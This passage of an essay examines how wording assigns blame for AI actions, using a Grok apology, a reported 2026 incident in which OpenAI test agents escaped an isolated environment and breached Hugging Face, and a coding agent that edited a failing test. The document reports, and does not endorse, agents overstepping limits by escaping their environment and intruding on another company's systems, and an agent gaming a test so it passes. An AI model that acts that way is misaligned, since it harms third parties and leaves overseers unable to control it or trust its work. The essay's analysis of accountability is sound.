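The study shows that blaming an AI can hurt a person whom nobody meant to blame, but it doesn't show that the word "decided" causes this, because jurors who judged the same story all read the same description of it. Every juror could also blame the AI at first, before the researchers removed that option. Without a comparison group that never had the option, we cannot tell whether offering the AI as a candidate for blame increased the blame that victims received.

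### An apology from Grok

Published reports show how wording can mislead, though we don't know its average effect on readers. A user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to write an apology for producing a sexualised image of minors. In January 2026, news outlets reported that Grok had apologised, and some treated the text as a company statement. When another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, Grok wrote that too.

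Grok did not decide to apologise even in the selection sense, because the user had told it to. The apology was also not evidence that xAI had accepted responsibility, since nobody at the company had to approve it. Readers who took it at face value could think that someone accountable had already responded to the complaint, even though journalists still needed to ask xAI what it had done wrong and what it would change.

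xAI may well be responsible for what Grok publishes, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's advice, but that would not make Grok's apology an official company statement. A newspaper can be liable for a reader's letter that it prints, even though the letter does not give the editor's opinion. Moffatt also relied on the chatbot for information about a service the airline sold, whereas a person who asks Grok for an apology and then for a refusal has no similar reason to treat either as company policy.

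### Reports on the Hugging Face intrusion

People have described the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in very different ways. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) is a news report on a Senate hearing about the attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) discussed it in an article on new legislation, and Dickinson Wright quotes OpenAI's explanation.

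| Source | What acts | What the phrase says OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnan | "hundreds of AI agents" that breached Hugging Face | Created the agents |
| Davis Wright Tremaine | Agents that escaped a "purportedly isolated" test environment | Was testing the models |
| OpenAI, as quoted by Dickinson Wright | "models resorting to misaligned strategies" | Nothing |
| Goedecke | Agents that "decided to work together" | Had the agents as its own |

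Only one of these phrases uses "decided", and it also identifies the agents as OpenAI's. OpenAI's phrase doesn't use the word, but it doesn't mention any human choice either. Davis Wright Tremaine's "purportedly isolated" draws the most attention to people, because it makes the reader ask who said the environment was isolated and whether they had checked. None of the phrases mentions that OpenAI had switched off the model's safety mechanisms for the test, which Salvaggio considers central.

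Replacing "decided to work together" with "worked together" would therefore do little to help readers see OpenAI's part. Adding a sentence saying that OpenAI ran the agents with those mechanisms off and without monitoring would help more, and would make "the agents decided" hard to mistake for an excuse.

### When "it is only a tool" misleads

Ronacher's way of speaking carries the opposite risk. "I opened that pull request" is a good way to accept responsibility, but if maintainers want to know why the request removed a file, it could lead them to think Ronacher had a reason for removing it, when he may not have known it was gone. They need to know that he gave the tool a general task and that the tool's process selected the removal.

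He also writes that if such a machine drops your database, "it was not at fault, you were". That may be true of a user who ignored an obvious danger, but it is less fair to one who followed the developer's instructions and had no way to know that the agent would act as it did. The developer or the company that hosted the database might then deserve some or most of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues connect their findings to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human operator takes too much of the responsibility for an automated system's failure. People who insist that the machine is only a tool can put its user in that position by treating the user as the obvious culprit.

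Describing an AI agent as a tool can also lead people to make the wrong accusation. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" suggests that someone at OpenAI gave the order, and there is no evidence of that. The better-supported complaint is that OpenAI ran capable agents without adequate safeguards. A prosecutor would need different evidence for each accusation, and a company could truthfully rebut the first while nobody examined the second.

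Investigators also cannot assume that somebody saw the act and allowed it. At the hearing that Krishnan covered, Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told senators that agents do so much, so quickly, that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Companies instead use other AI systems to monitor the agents.

The same mistake could happen with the coding agent that edited the failing test. If the colleague writes that the programmer "changed the test using a coding tool", their manager may look for her reason and reprimand her for cheating, though she asked only for the test to pass. She may still have to answer for accepting the result without reading it, but a reprimand for cheating would punish her for a choice she did not make, and the agent would still be able to edit the tests.
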